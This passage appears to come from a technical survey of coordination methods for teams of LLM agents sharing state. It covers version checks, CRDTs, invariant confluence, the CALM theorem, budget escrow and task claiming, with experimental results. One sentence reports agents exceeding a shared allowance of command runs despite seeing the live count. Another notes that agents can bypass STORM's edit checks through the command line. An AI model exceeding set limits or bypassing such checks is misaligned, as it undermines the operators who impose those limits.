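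*From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (2026) proposes a method that relies less on judgment. Before an agent carries out a pending action, the system checks whether current evidence still meets the action's stated conditions. This check doesn't put the agents in sequence or repair earlier writes, and someone has to state the conditions.

Even if all three assumptions hold, CoAgent's guarantee covers only the final state. Suppose maintenance agent A ranks before B, and B shuts down the second server. When A reads y, the filter hides B's write and returns 1, so A shuts down the first server, leaving neither running. B receives a notification, realises that its server was the last one, and starts it again. The final state, with only the second server up, is correct for A followed by B, but the service was down until B reacted. A designer could avoid this by classing a shutdown as irreversible,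 which would make B wait for A to finish.

### Ten contended workloads

Lyu and colleagues took five office tasks from the WorkBench benchmark and five tasks from AIOpsLab, and wrote a conflicting task for each. They ran every pair ten times under each method, using the inexpensive model DeepSeek v4 flash. A trial passed if its outcome matched the result of running the two tasks one after the other, in either order. One pair was the canary case, in which an agent copied a bad image while another was repairing it.

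| Method | Speed (serial = 1) | Tokens (serial = 1) | Deadlocks or restarts per trial | Canary case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | 1 | 1 | none | 50.2 s, correct |
| No coordination | about 1.5 | about 1 | none | 31.8 s, wrong |
| Two-phase locking | 1.04 | above 1 | 0.81 | 53.1 s, correct |
| Optimistic control | 0.93 | 1.83 | 0.95 | 63.7 s, correct |
| CoAgent | 1.4 | 1.15 | none | 32.8 s, correct |

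Only 13 per cent of the uncoordinated trials passed. Locking and optimistic control were far more reliable, but locking was hardly faster than running one agent at a time and optimistic control was slower. CoAgent kept most of the speed gained by running agents in parallel and came within 5 per cent of serial correctness. In five of its 100 trials, an agent misjudged whether a notification mattered. These are failures of the self-healing assumption, and Lyu and colleagues expect them to become rarer with stronger models.

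In the canary case under locking, both agents took shared locks on much of the cluster and deadlocked after about 16 seconds. The canary agent lost its work, restarted, and waited again until the repair agent committed. Under optimistic concurrency control, the canary agent began by listing the whole cluster, so every repair counted as a conflict, and it discarded about 32 seconds of work. With CoAgent, the canary agent received a notification that the image it had copied had changed. It corrected that one field and kept the rest, and the repair was complete 6.4 seconds after the change.

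The researchers built every pair to conflict, so the 13 per cent pass rate can't be used to estimate how often uncoordinated agents fail in ordinary use. Each trial also had only two agents, so the results don't show how well CoAgent would work with dozens, when notifications and held-back actions could become much more frequent.

### STORM: rejecting edits based on outdated files

STORM, which Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, built for programming teams, applies optimistic control to single edits rather than whole tasks. A manager agent divides a project among several engineer agents, which all work in one directory. Every file has a version number that goes up with each edit, and STORM remembers which version of each file an agent has read. It accepts an edit only if

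v_seen(g) = v_current(g) for every file g that the agent has read.

STORM's check covers the file the agent is editing and any others it consulted. In the example where one agent renames a function while another writes code that calls it, STORM would reject the new code because the second agent had read the old version of the helper file.

A rejected agent keeps its reasoning so far instead of restarting its task. It receives the file's current content, the changes since it last looked and a list of other outdated files. Yang and colleagues recommend such feedback over a bare instruction to retry, provided the model can use it. STORM also briefly reserves the file for the rejected agent, so that two agents don't keep invalidating each other's edits. Each agent must put a one-line comment above the code it changes, saying who changed it and why.

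Liu and colleagues tested STORM on Commit0-Lite, a set of 16 Python libraries whose code agents have to rewrite until the tests pass. They compared it with a single agent and with a team whose members worked in separate copies and merged their changes afterwards. These are the results with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and four engineers:

| Set-up | Average pass rate per library | Share of all tests passed |
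|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 66.4% | 20.7% |
| Separate copies, merged later | 63.8% | 24.6% |
| STORM | 82.5% | 46.2% |
| STORM without the comments | 70.9% | 26.6% |

STORM's advantage over separate copies was greatest in libraries whose files depended heavily on one another, where its average pass rate was 70.9 per cent, against 36.3 per cent for separate copies. The comments seem to account for much of the gain. Without them, STORM's pass rate across all tests was only two percentage points higher than that of the team with separate copies. Version checks stop an agent from building on an outdated file but don't tell it what the other agents are trying to do.

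The results were more mixed with Qwen 3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro. STORM again passed the largest share of all tests, but a single agent had the better average per library (75.3 per cent against 70.5 with Qwen, and 65.2 against 63.2 with DeepSeek). With Claude, raising the maximum number of engineers from two to eight increased the share of tests passed from 38.2 to 69.7 per cent and the cost from $199 to $429, while the running time stayed about the same.

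STORM checks only edits made through its own file editor. An agent can bypass it by changing a file from the command line. STORM detects such changes afterwards but can't prevent them. It also treats any two changes to the same file as a conflict, even if they concern unrelated functions, so files that all the agents use become bottlenecks.

The check doesn't cover later changes either. Suppose one agent adds a call to a helper function, and another agent, which has read only the helper file, then renames that function. STORM's rule allows both edits, and the program breaks. A careful agent would search for callers first, but a command-line search would bypass the editor that records the agent's reads. Liu and colleagues found that many of the remaining failures arose after STORM had accepted the edits as up to date. The failed tests mostly involved wrong behaviour, missing functions or mismatched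 types.

### S-Bus: reconstructing what an agent read

Khan's S-Bus, which the previous section introduced, applies a similar check to any items that agents fetch over HTTP. Agents don't have to declare what they read, because the server logs which version of each item they fetched. Before accepting a write, the server briefly locks the store and compares every logged version with the current one.

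In Khan's example, four agents work on a bug in Django, a web framework. Two of them read a database schema written for PostgreSQL, and a third then changes it to SQLite. Without the check, the two would save a migration script and a set of tests for the wrong database, and nobody would see an error. S-Bus rejects both writes, and the agents fetch the new schema and try again.

The check is as reliable as those of established databases. Khan ran the same kinds of workload on S-Bus, PostgreSQL in its serializable mode and Redis, a fast data store. None of them accepted a write based on an outdated logged version in 809,710 attempts. Khan presents S-Bus's advantage as convenience, since ordinary databases offer the same protection to anyone who builds the connection.

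Retries become a problem when many agents write to the same item. With four agents, 68 per cent of attempts collided, and with 16, 87 per cent did. S-Bus allows five attempts by default. If collisions are independent, an agent competing with 15 others has about an even chance (1 − 0.87⁵) of saving its work within five attempts, and needs 22 attempts for a 95 per cent chance. Khan warns that real collisions come in bursts, so agents would need more attempts than this. Each retry can require the agent to go through another round of reasoning.

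S-Bus also can't detect an agent that reasons from old information while presenting a current version number. Khan tested this by having one agent stop fetching a shared item and work from an old copy in its prompt, and S-Bus accepted its writes. Surprisingly, a language-model judge found corrupted results less often in these runs (29.1 per cent) than when every agent had current information (40.6 per cent). Khan attributes this to the agents with current information all seeing the same problem and proposing overlapping fixes, while the outdated agent worked on something else.

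Khan states that S-Bus's guarantees cover structural conflicts among the reads it can observe, but not whether the agents' contributions make sense together. The clearest example is the shared documents in the previous section, which all contained contradictions even with the check on. Khan therefore recommends S-Bus when each agent writes its own item and reads the others', and recommends that agents take turns when they must write to the same item.

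## CRDTs: copies that always merge

Locks, version checks and notifications all make an agent wait, repeat work or respond to a message when another agent changes something it relies on. A conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT) avoids this by giving each agent its own copy of the data, where its writes take effect immediately. Software later merges the copies by a rule that gives the same result regardless of the order in which the changes arrive. Collaborative text editors use CRDTs to let several people type in one document, and researchers have begun to build shared workspaces for coding agents with them.

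### Strong eventual consistency

*Conflict-free Replicated Data Types* (Shapiro, Preguiça and colleagues, 2011) defines eventual consistency by three conditions. Every update that reaches one working copy eventually reaches all of them, copies that have received the same updates eventually become equivalent, and every operation finishes. Two copies are equivalent if every query returns the same answer on both.

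The second "eventually" allows a system to apply an update, later find that it conflicts with another, and roll it back. The copies then have to coordinate to agree on what to roll back, and an agent may already have spent minutes on work that builds on the value being rolled back. Strong eventual consistency rules this out by requiring that copies which have received the same updates are already equivalent. A copy can accept reads and writes while cut off from the network, and the guarantee holds even if all but one of the copies crash.

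One way to build a CRDT is to send every operation to every copy. This works if concurrent operations commute, meaning that they have the same result in either order, and if the network delivers each operation exactly once and never before the operations that led to it. The other way is for each copy to send its whole state to others from time to time, and for the receiver to merge that state into its own. Such a state-based type must meet three conditions:

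1. The possible states have a partial order in which any two states have a least upper bound, the lowest state that is at least as high as both.
2. Merging two states gives their least upper bound.
3. An update moves a copy up the order or leaves it where it is, but never moves it down.

Sets that can only grow are a simple example. A set is "higher" than another set if it contains all of that set's elements and more. Neither {a} nor {b} contains the other, and their least upper bound is {a, b}, so merging means taking the union. Taking least upper bounds is always commutative (the order of the two states doesn't matter), associative (the grouping of several merges doesn't matter) and idempotent (merging a state with itself changes nothing).

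Shapiro and colleagues prove that these conditions force convergence by going through the ways in which two copies can come to have the same updates. A shorter argument gives the same result. For each update u, let r(u) be the state of the copy where an agent made the update, immediately afterwards. At every moment, a copy's state is the least upper bound of the initial state and the r(u) of every update it has received:

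- This is true at the start, when there are no updates.
- If an agent updates a copy in state s, the copy moves up to r(u). Since r(u) is at least as high as s, the least upper bound of the two is r(u) itself.
- If a copy merges in another copy's state, the result is the least upper bound of everything in both collections. Commutativity and associativity make the order irrelevant, and idempotence means that updates which both copies already had do no harm.

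A copy's state therefore depends only on which updates it has received, so two copies with the same updates have the same state. Messages can arrive late, twice or out of order, and some can get lost, as long as a newer state eventually arrives.

This argument doesn't depend on the competence of whoever makes the updates, so the copies will match even if a language model writes nonsense. A CRDT needs only software that follows the merge protocol and agents that change the data through the type's own operations. CoAgent's guarantee of a serial order, described in the previous section, depends on agents correctly judging which changes affect them.

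### A counter that merges

Suppose two agents on different machines count the bugs they find in a program. In *A comprehensive study of Convergent and Commutative Replicated Data Types*, Shapiro, Preguiça and colleagues (2011) explain why storing a single integer in each copy of the count fails. If merging takes the larger number and each agent has counted one bug, the merged total is 1 instead of 2. If merging adds the numbers, it isn't idempotent, so every repeated message raises the total.

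The solution gives each copy a list of numbers, with one entry for every copy. An agent raises only its own copy's entry. Merging two lists keeps the larger number in each position, and the total is the sum of the entries.

| Step | Agent A's copy | Agent B's copy |
|---|---|---|
| A finds one bug | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| B's copy merges in A's state | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| A finds two more bugs, B finds two | (3, 0) | (1, 2) |
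| each copy merges in the other's state | (3, 2) | (3, 2) |

The total is correctly 5, since A found three bugs and B found two. Adding the entries instead would have given (4, 2) and a total of 6, because both lists included A's first bug. Merging again leaves (3, 2) unchanged.

Subtraction would break the third condition, because it moves a copy down the order. A counter that can also go down therefore records decrements in a second list, which also only grows, and its value is the difference between the two totals. This design requires knowing all the copies in advance, which is awkward when agents launch other agents. Agents can instead add one uniquely labelled entry per bug to a growing set, which doesn't have this requirement.

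### Discarding a write or keeping both

Merging is harder when two agents assign different values to the same field. A last-writer-wins register attaches a unique timestamp to every write, and merging keeps the value with the highest timestamp. This satisfies all three conditions, so the register is a CRDT, but merging discards one of the writes. If one agent sets a trip's date to 14 June while another sets it to 21 June, every copy ends up with the same date and no trace of the other.

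Last-writer-wins can discard a correct value and keep a wrong one. Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab (2026), in *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested the rule on contradictory claims in agents' shared memory. It picked a wrong answer when the right one was among the claims in 12.2 per cent of the cases it decided on a question-answering benchmark, and in 23.3 per cent on a synthetic benchmark.

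Their alternative scores each claim by its age, its evidence and its source's record, and leaves close calls open. It reduced these errors to 3.9 and 12.7 per cent. However, it decided only 21 per cent of the question-answering cases, compared with 89 per cent for last-writer-wins, and it does not guarantee convergence. When agents submitted the same claims concurrently, the system reproduced the same final state in 30 per cent of runs on one workload and in none on two others. No claim was lost, but a different one could end up marked as active. This is probably because the claim already in memory stays active in a close call, so the result depends on which claim arrived first.

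A multi-value register keeps every concurrent value until someone overwrites them. *StateFuse* (Volkov, Li and Luo, 2026) presents an agent memory that preserves conflicts in a similar way and compares it with one that keeps only the latest value. On 282 benchmark questions about conflicting facts, both reached 97.5 per cent accuracy, largely because the latest fact was usually correct. But the memory that preserved conflicts showed the agent a contradiction on all 282 questions, while the other showed none. In a simulated task where agents could verify a value before acting, agents that saw both values always succeeded. Those that saw only the latest succeeded 60 per cent of the time and otherwise acted confidently on a wrong value. Simpler memories that kept both values did as well as StateFuse, so the benefit came from keeping both values and not from the rest of its design.

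CRDTs for text also keep both writes, typically by giving each character a permanent identifier that determines its place. But when two users insert text at the same point, their characters can be interleaved. In an example from *Real Differences between OT and CRDT for Co-Editors* (2018), one user inserts "ab" between the letters of "XY" while another inserts "AB" there. With the Logoot algorithm, both copies can end up as "XaAbBY". *OpSets* (2018) points out that interleaving whole passages this way would probably make them incomprehensible, and that an earlier formal specification of collaborative editing allowed it. *The Art of the Fugue* (2023) found the problem in almost all the text algorithms it surveyed, and introduced two new ones that minimise it.

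Insertions can be incompatible even when the merge keeps each one intact. *AgentRoom* (Cho and Lee, 2026) describes two agents that insert incompatible signatures for a function (its name and the inputs it takes) at the same place in a file. The merge keeps both, and the program no longer compiles. Last-writer-wins would have dropped one, and the program might have compiled.

### CodeCRDT

*CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025) tested a CRDT as the only means of coordination between coding agents. An "outliner" agent writes the skeleton of a program, with placeholders for the missing parts. Up to five other agents then claim placeholders and fill them in, all editing one document through Yjs, an open source CRDT library. They don't message each other, but they can see each other's edits and adapt to them.

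Pugachev ran each of six small web programming tasks 50 times with the Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents working in parallel and 50 times with them working in sequence, for 600 trials in all.

| Task | In sequence | In parallel | Change in time | Change in code length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 45.5 s | 35.9 s | −21.1% | −11% |
| Markdown editor | 69.3 s | 64.3 s | −7.2% | −12% |
| Registration form | 56.1 s | 52.2 s | −7.1% | +10% |
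| Dashboard | 64.4 s | 83.2 s | +29.1% | +98% |
| Pomodoro timer | 56.3 s | 76.5 s | +35.9% | +82% |
| Algorithm visualizer | 66.4 s | 92.6 s | +39.4% | +189% |

The three tasks that took longer with parallel agents are also the ones where those agents wrote far more code. Pugachev therefore argues that coordination isn't the main reason for the slowdown, and calculates that parallel agents were faster per character on five of the six tasks. That measure is generous because it rewards longer code, and the user asked for a dashboard, not 38,000 characters of code. The extra code may have had some value, since a language-model judge rated the parallel programs 25 per cent higher for performance. But it also rated them 7.7 per cent lower for code quality, and no human checked its ratings.

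The copies converged in every trial and no merge needed manual repair, but it is less clear whether the merged code made sense. Pugachev estimates that 5–10 per cent of runs had semantic conflicts, where edits merge without trouble but contradict each other, such as two declarations of the same variable. The estimate comes from inspecting 60 of the 600 runs by hand, so it represents three to six runs. It is also hard to reconcile with Pugachev's rates of 20 per cent for simple tasks and 80 per cent for complex ones, which can't average below 20. Even if half of the inspected runs were sequential and had no conflicts, the overall rate would be 10–40 per cent. The 5–10 per cent figure is therefore probably too low, at least for agents working in parallel.

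Both modes used the same CRDT, so the experiment measures the effect of working in parallel, not the effect of the CRDT. It can't show whether locks or version checks would have done better.

### How often agents choose the same file

A CRDT has to merge conflicting edits only when agents work on the same thing, and Cho and Lee give a formula for how often that happens. If N agents each pick one of K files at random, the probability that at least two pick the same file is

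p = 1 − (1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K) … (1 − (N − 1)/K).

Each factor is the chance that the next agent avoids all the files already taken. With two agents and five files, p = 1 − 4/5 = 0.20. With ten agents and fifty files, the product is 0.98 × 0.96 × … × 0.82 ≈ 0.38, so p is about 0.62. The collision risk is about three times as high in the second case, even though there are twice as many files per agent, because ten agents form 45 pairs that could collide and two agents form only one.

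These figures cover a single round of choices. If the two agents choose afresh for each of five edits, the chance of at least one collision rises to 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. Cho and Lee treat the formula as a lower bound, because agents with the same task tend to choose the same files. Merging preserves both agents' edits when they collide, but it doesn't make collisions less likely.

### AgentRoom

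In Cho and Lee's AgentRoom, agents share a workspace, and a CRDT merges their edits within two seconds. To prevent collisions, agents can also claim a file, see who has claimed which files, and message the whole group. The system refuses a claim on a file that another agent has already claimed, but it doesn't stop an agent from editing a file without claiming it.

The main experiment gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 one task, building a financial ledger of at least 15 files within ten minutes. Cho and Lee compared six set-ups, with two agents in each of the last four. Another instance of Sonnet 4.6 scored the results from 0 to 1. Cho and Lee later ran the saved programs to check ten basic functions, such as starting up and creating an account.

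| Set-up | Mean score | Standard deviation | Scored runs | Working functions, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements, design and coding in sequence | 0.333 | 0.197 | 6 | 1.46 |
| One agent | 0.544 | 0.222 | 32 | 3.67 |
| Separate workspaces, merged afterwards | 0.456 | 0.178 | 12 | 1.00 |
| Shared CRDT workspace alone | 0.575 | 0.155 | 11 | 4.91 |
| The same, with a prompt to collaborate | 0.588 | 0.188 | 7 | 4.70 |
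| Full AgentRoom | 0.669 | 0.140 | 14 | 5.06 |

Merging separate workspaces afterwards did worse than using one agent. The merge kept the later version of each file, effectively last-writer-wins for whole files, so the second agent's main server file silently replaced the first agent's. All the merged programs started, but none passed any of the other nine checks. The gap of 0.213 between this set-up and the full AgentRoom is statistically significant (p = 0.003).

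Cho and Lee conclude that coordination is the key, rather than the CRDT or parallel work, but the evidence for that is weaker. The full AgentRoom scored 0.094 more than the shared workspace alone, but with so few runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference is roughly −0.03 to 0.22. Cho and Lee also found that the interval for the step that adds the coordination tools includes zero, and they claim only that the averages came out in this order. When they ran the programs, the shared workspace alone was almost as good as the full system (4.91 against 5.06 working functions). With a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, the scores were nearly identical, at 0.657 in 7 runs and 0.662 in 17.

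Claiming files doesn't seem to have been decisive either. Across 65 AgentRoom runs with various models, scores were higher on average when agents changed some files without claiming them (0.67) than when they claimed every file (0.58). In some cases, an agent made the unclaimed edit to fix a bug that was holding up the others.

Most of the benefit may therefore come from sharing a workspace, where agents can read each other's files as they work. It's unclear whether the CRDT itself helps, because no set-up gave the agents an ordinary shared folder without one.

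The best-supported result is that two agents working in AgentRoom were less likely than a single agent to give up early and leave little more than a stub. Across four tasks and three models, this happened in 40 of 131 runs with one agent and 5 of 94 with two. The pairs used about twice as much computing in the same time, so part of their advantage may come from having a second chance at the task.

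The mean score on the ledger task rose from 0.544 with one agent to 0.669 with two, then fell to 0.553 with three and 0.489 with four. The number of messages grew faster than the number of agents, but Cho and Lee haven't tested whether this caused the decline. The best number of agents also depends on the measure, since groups of three had the most passing tests, which the agents wrote themselves.

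### CRDTs and the five tests

Of the five tests in the first section, agreement is the only one that every CRDT is guaranteed by design to pass once all copies have received all updates.

Whether the merged result matches a serial order depends on the data type. Increments to a counter commute, so the merged total is the same as in any serial order. Khan notes that a CRDT can make protection against lost updates unnecessary where effects commute, but that no merge restores a serial order where they don't. In an example adapted from Shapiro and colleagues, one agent adds Ana to a rota and removes Ben, while another adds Ben and removes Ana. If the rota is a set in which additions win over concurrent removals, both people end up on it. If the agents had taken turns, only one of them would be on it.

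CRDTs don't ensure fit, because merging considers one item at a time. If the two maintenance agents from the section on isolation each record their shutdown in their own copy of the server records, the two writes merge without conflict. Every copy then correctly records that no server is running. Rules that involve only one item can fail too. If a counter must not go below zero and two agents each subtract 1 from their own copy when it is at 1, the copies converge to −1.

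Merging stops once the updates stop, but the agents decide when to stop updating. The two agents that keep halving x and y in response to each other would still do so with a CRDT, and the copies would agree on each new pair of numbers.

Copies that agree can also be wrong. In the canary case, if several sites had kept their own records of the cluster, a CRDT would have spread the faulty image's name to all of them.

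## Which rules survive merging without coordination

A CRDT makes copies agree, but the state they agree on can still break a rule. In the previous section, for example, a counter that should never go below zero ended up at −1. Other rules always survive a merge. If every bug report needs a title and agents only file reports that have one, the merged list can't contain an untitled report. Two results from database research distinguish these two kinds of rules, and so show when agents can act without coordination, meaning without first waiting for or agreeing with one another.

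### Invariant confluence

Bailis and colleagues call the relevant property invariant confluence. A set of operations has this property for a given invariant if, whenever two copies start from the same valid state and independently reach valid states through those operations, merging the results produces a valid state.

The two maintenance agents fail this test. Both servers are initially up, so (x, y) = (1, 1), and at least one must stay up. Agent A's shutdown gives (0, 1) and agent B's gives (1, 0), which are both valid. A merge that keeps both changes gives (0, 0), which breaks the rule. Starting servers is confluent for the same rule. Confluence depends on both the operations and the rule. For example, deleting users can't break a rule that user IDs are unique, but two deletions can together break a rule that at least one user exists.

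The canary anomaly arises in the same way. Repairing the image and creating the canary each satisfy the rule that a canary must match its deployment, but their combined result violates it.

### Why the condition is exact

Bailis and colleagues prove that invariant confluence is both necessary and sufficient for working without coordination. Their model makes four demands:

1. Every copy satisfies the invariant at all times.
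2. If a change keeps the invariant on the copy where an agent makes it, the system accepts it.
3. Copies that can communicate eventually hold the same data.
4. The progress of an operation depends only on the data it reads, not on what other operations are doing.

Confluence is sufficient for a rule to survive merging without coordination. Each copy can check every change against its own data, reject any that would break the rule, and merge with other copies whenever possible. Every new state is then valid, because it comes from either a checked change or a merge of two valid states, which is valid by confluence.

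The two maintenance agents show why it is necessary. If the connection between their copies is cut, A's copy looks exactly as it would if B were doing nothing, so the second and fourth demands require it to accept A's shutdown. B's copy must likewise accept B's shutdown. When the connection returns, the third demand requires a merge, and the merged state violates the first. A system therefore has to let the rule break, refuse changes that may have been safe, keep the copies apart permanently, or make the agents coordinate. A stronger model doesn't help, because the argument depends only on what information each copy has.

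Unlike serializability, invariant confluence requires the designer to list the rules. A system that relies on it protects only those rules, which is a serious limitation when many of a team's rules are unwritten. But it depends less on the agents than serializability does, because each copy checks the changes themselves against the list. An agent that reasons badly or from old information therefore can't break a listed rule.

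### The CALM theorem

Hellerstein and Alvaro (2019), in *Keeping CALM*, start from the conclusions a program draws rather than the states it may enter. A program P is monotonic if, for any sets of input S and T,

S ⊆ T implies P(S) ⊆ P(T).

The CALM theorem ("consistency as logical monotonicity") states that a program can run across several machines without coordination and still give consistent results if and only if it is monotonic, meaning that new input can add conclusions but never retract any. Results are consistent if they don't depend on the order or timing of messages.

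An agent that finds a call to a function in version 12 of a file can report it at once, since nothing it learns later will change what version 12 contains. But before it concludes that no file calls the function, it has to know that it has seen every relevant file, because one unread file could refute that conclusion. Even if all the relevant files are on its own machine, it must ask the other machines whether they have any more. Hellerstein and Alvaro distinguish this coordination from merely fetching data.

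CALM and invariant confluence are compatible, though they can seem to disagree when payments have a limit. Collecting payments is monotonic because the list only grows, yet the total can exceed the limit. The non-monotonic step is concluding that there is enough money for another payment. *Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) extends the theorem to tasks with several acceptable outcomes and shows that invariant confluence is a special case. The extended test is whether any answers that separate copies might give can later grow into one acceptable answer that includes them all. In the server example, no acceptable answer can include both "the first server is down" and "the second server is down". Hellerstein calls choosing either one a commitment, meaning an irrevocable decision that rules out an alternative.

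The original theorem applies to asynchronous systems, in which messages can take any length of time to arrive. *A Datalog-based Computational Model for Coordination-free, Data-Parallel Systems* (2014) shows that the "only if" half can fail when machines work in synchronised rounds and broadcast their messages. A machine that has received nothing by the end of such a round can treat that as proof that nothing was sent. This exception matters for the claim protocols below.

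### Sorting what agents do

The two results allow a designer to sort common actions:

| Action | Rule | Safe without coordination? |
|---|---|---|
| Add a finding or a test | all contributions stay on record | yes |
| Add a reference to an existing item | every reference has a target | yes, if nobody deletes targets |
| Delete an item that others may reference | every reference has a target | no |
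| Choose a particular name | names are unique | no |
| Generate any unused name | names are unique | yes, if each agent has its own range |
| Number items 1, 2, 3 and so on | no gaps or repeats | no |
| Add money to a shared budget | the balance never falls below zero | yes |
| Spend from a shared budget | the balance never falls below zero | no |
| Declare a job finished | no earlier work turns up later | no, unless the full list of work is known |

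Whether a change needs coordination can depend on the rule. An agent can safely add a test without coordinating if the rule is that no test gets lost, but not if the rule is that all tests must pass, because another agent may be changing the code that the test covers.

Deletion becomes safe if it also removes everything that refers to the deleted item, which databases call a cascading delete. This may work poorly for agents, because if one agent deletes a module while another writes code that uses it, the merge would satisfy the rule by deleting the new code.

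Agents can keep names unique without coordination if each one puts its own identifier at the front of every name it creates. Consecutive numbers do need coordination, but an agent can delay it until the end. Bailis and colleagues did this for order numbers in the TPC-C benchmark. Each transaction used a temporary ID and took its final number from a counter on a single server just before committing. Ten of the benchmark's twelve rules needed no coordination, and the system processed new orders about 25 times as fast as earlier systems. Agents that write numbered database migrations could use the same method.

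Declaring a job finished is risky because a message about earlier work may still be on its way. Hellerstein and Alvaro discuss an online shop in which a server may receive the checkout message before the last item for the basket. They solve this by having the checkout message list every earlier change, so the server can wait until it has them all. CodeCRDT, Pugachev's system for parallel coding agents, can do something similar because one agent writes all the placeholders before the others start. The agent evaluating the program waits until the number of completed placeholders reaches the total. This would fail if the other agents could add placeholders as they worked, since nobody would know the final number.

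*When Coordination Is Avoidable* (Ju, 2026) tested the distinction on teams of AI agents. GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each attempted ten tasks ten times, with and without an orchestrator that planned the work and reconciled conflicts. Without the orchestrator, each agent saw only its own subtask, and software joined the outputs.

| Type of task | Valid results without an orchestrator |
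|---|---|
| Four monotonic tasks, such as a security audit | 90–100% |
| Two tasks that pass work on in a fixed order | 60–100% |
| Four tasks that divide up a budget, staff, a production schedule or a work backlog | 0% on every model |

The orchestrator rescued many of the runs in the last group, but runs with an orchestrator used 2.3 to 4.4 times as many tokens. The zeros are partly due to the experiment's design, because agents couldn't find out what the others were asking for, but they match the pattern Ju found in 65 standard business workflows, where all 17 that needed coordination involved a limited shared resource. However, when Ju divided ten of the workflows into subtasks differently, three changed category. Dividing up the resource in advance can change a workflow's category.

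### Four agents and a budget of 100

Suppose four agents share a budget of 100 and each wants to spend 40. Each checks its own copy of the budget, sees that nothing has been spent, and pays. Every copy shows a valid total of 40, but the merged total is 160. In the worst case, each agent spends the full 100 and the total reaches 400.

Escrow prevents this by dividing up the right to spend beforehand. Each agent gets an allowance of 25 and can't spend more than that. If sᵢ is what agent i has spent, then

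s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ ≤ 25 + 25 + 25 + 25 = 100.

Only agent i can change sᵢ, so a merge can't push sᵢ over 25. The rule that each agent must stay within 25 is therefore confluent. It is stricter than the rule that the total must stay within 100, which isn't confluent, so enforcing it also keeps the total within 100.

*Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (2015) builds allowances into a CRDT called the Bounded Counter. Each copy calculates its remaining allowance as

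added here + received from others − given to others − spent here,

and refuses any spending beyond that. If agent 1 starts with all 100 and gives 25 to each of the others, it has 100 − 75 = 25 left.

However, the system will reject some spending that the budget could cover. Suppose the agents need 40, 20, 20 and 20, which adds up to the full budget of 100. Agent 1 has to stop at 25, while each of the others has 5 left over. If the job requires a single purchase of 30, no agent can make it, even with the whole budget unspent.

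Agents can transfer unused allowances, but this requires communication because the giver has to deduct the money before the receiver can spend it. *Just-Right Consistency* (2018) describes a compromise in which an agent spends without communicating as long as its own share is large enough. A designer can make transfers rarer by giving larger shares to the agents likely to need them.

Software has to enforce a shared allowance. In Heng's experiment from the first section, agents exceeded their shared allowance of command runs even when they could see the live count. The software also needs to reserve the maximum cost of an action, since the price of a model call is often unknown until it finishes.

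A lost reply can break even a correctly divided budget. In an example from Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, agents A and B may each make one payment:

1. B makes its payment.
2. A sends its payment request, but the reply gets lost.
3. The controller hears nothing, assumes that A has failed, and refunds A's allowance.
4. B receives the refund and makes another payment.
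5. A's original payment goes through, which makes three payments on a budget for two.

Zhu and Wang's protocol never refunds money just because time has passed. An uncertain payment stays charged until there is proof that it went through or had no effect, or until the system writes the money off. This can lock up money that nobody spent. Zhu and Wang also prove that if two groups of agents lose contact, a sum not assigned to either group can't remain available to both without risking double spending. They tested the protocol with a model checker and simulated crashes, but not with live AI agents.

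### Claiming a task

Agents that divide up work often need a rule that at most one of them works on each task. This rule isn't confluent, because a state where only A has started a task and a state where only B has started it are each valid, but merging them breaks the rule. The theorem of Bailis and colleagues implies that no protocol can guarantee the rule if every agent may start any free task without coordination.

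CodeCRDT tries to manage with a short wait. An agent looks for an unclaimed placeholder, writes its own name in the shared record, waits 50 milliseconds and rereads the record. If its name is still there, it starts work. The record is a last-writer-wins register, so every copy eventually shows the same name. But Pugachev reports that updates take a median of 50 ms to spread, and 200 ms at the 95th percentile. Suppose two agents claim a placeholder at the same moment, updates take 200 ms, and B's write takes precedence:

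| Time | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | writes "A" | writes "B" |
| 50 ms | rereads "A" and starts work | rereads "B" and starts work |
| 200 ms | its copy changes to "B" | its copy still reads "B" |

Although the copies converge and the field never holds two names, both agents are doing the task. The merge determines which name stays in the record but can't undo A's decision to start.

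Pugachev's proof that only one agent can succeed assumes that the copies have converged before the agents reread them. With a median delay of 50 ms, about half of all updates would take at least as long as the agents wait before rereading. Elsewhere, Pugachev gives a synchronisation time of under 10 ms, which would make late updates much rarer. The paper doesn't report how often two agents took the same placeholder.

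A 50 ms wait can fail even if no update takes that long. Suppose every update takes 45 ms. A writes its claim at 0 ms, and B, which hasn't seen it yet, writes its own at 40 ms. A rereads the record at 50 ms and starts, because B's claim doesn't arrive until 85 ms. B rereads at 90 ms and, if its write takes precedence, starts too. The wait has to cover the longest possible delay twice, once for A's claim to reach B and once for a competing claim to reach A. For a delay of 200 ms, that means 400 ms, and 5 per cent of updates take longer still. Waiting can replace coordination only if the network guarantees a maximum delay, as in the synchronous exception to CALM, and ordinary networks don't guarantee one.

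In AgentRoom, the shared workspace built by Cho and Lee, an agent claims a file by sending a request to a server and waiting for the answer. The server handles each claim as an indivisible step, so if two agents claim the same file, it grants the first claim and rejects the second, however close together they arrive. This is coordination, since neither agent starts until the server has resolved the competing claims. Each claim requires one exchange of messages, a negligible delay for an agent that will then work for minutes, but no agent can claim a file while the server is unreachable. CodeCRDT already sends its updates through a central server, so it could have resolved claims there with little extra overhead.

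The agents can also settle ownership in advance. Hellerstein notes that two participants can't make conflicting commitments if only one of them is ever allowed to make the choice. For example, a planner could give each agent a fixed set of placeholders before work begins. The drawback is similar to that of a spending allowance, because an agent that finishes early can't take over another's tasks without asking.

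Ownership also has to survive crashes. CodeCRDT releases a claim after 120 seconds in case the agent has failed, but a slow agent looks the same as a failed one, so a second agent may start while the first is still working. Zhu and Wang handle the equivalent problem for budgets by numbering successive periods of ownership. The gateway that carries out actions rejects any request with an outdated number, so a former owner can't start anything new through it. This doesn't undo actions that have already taken effect.

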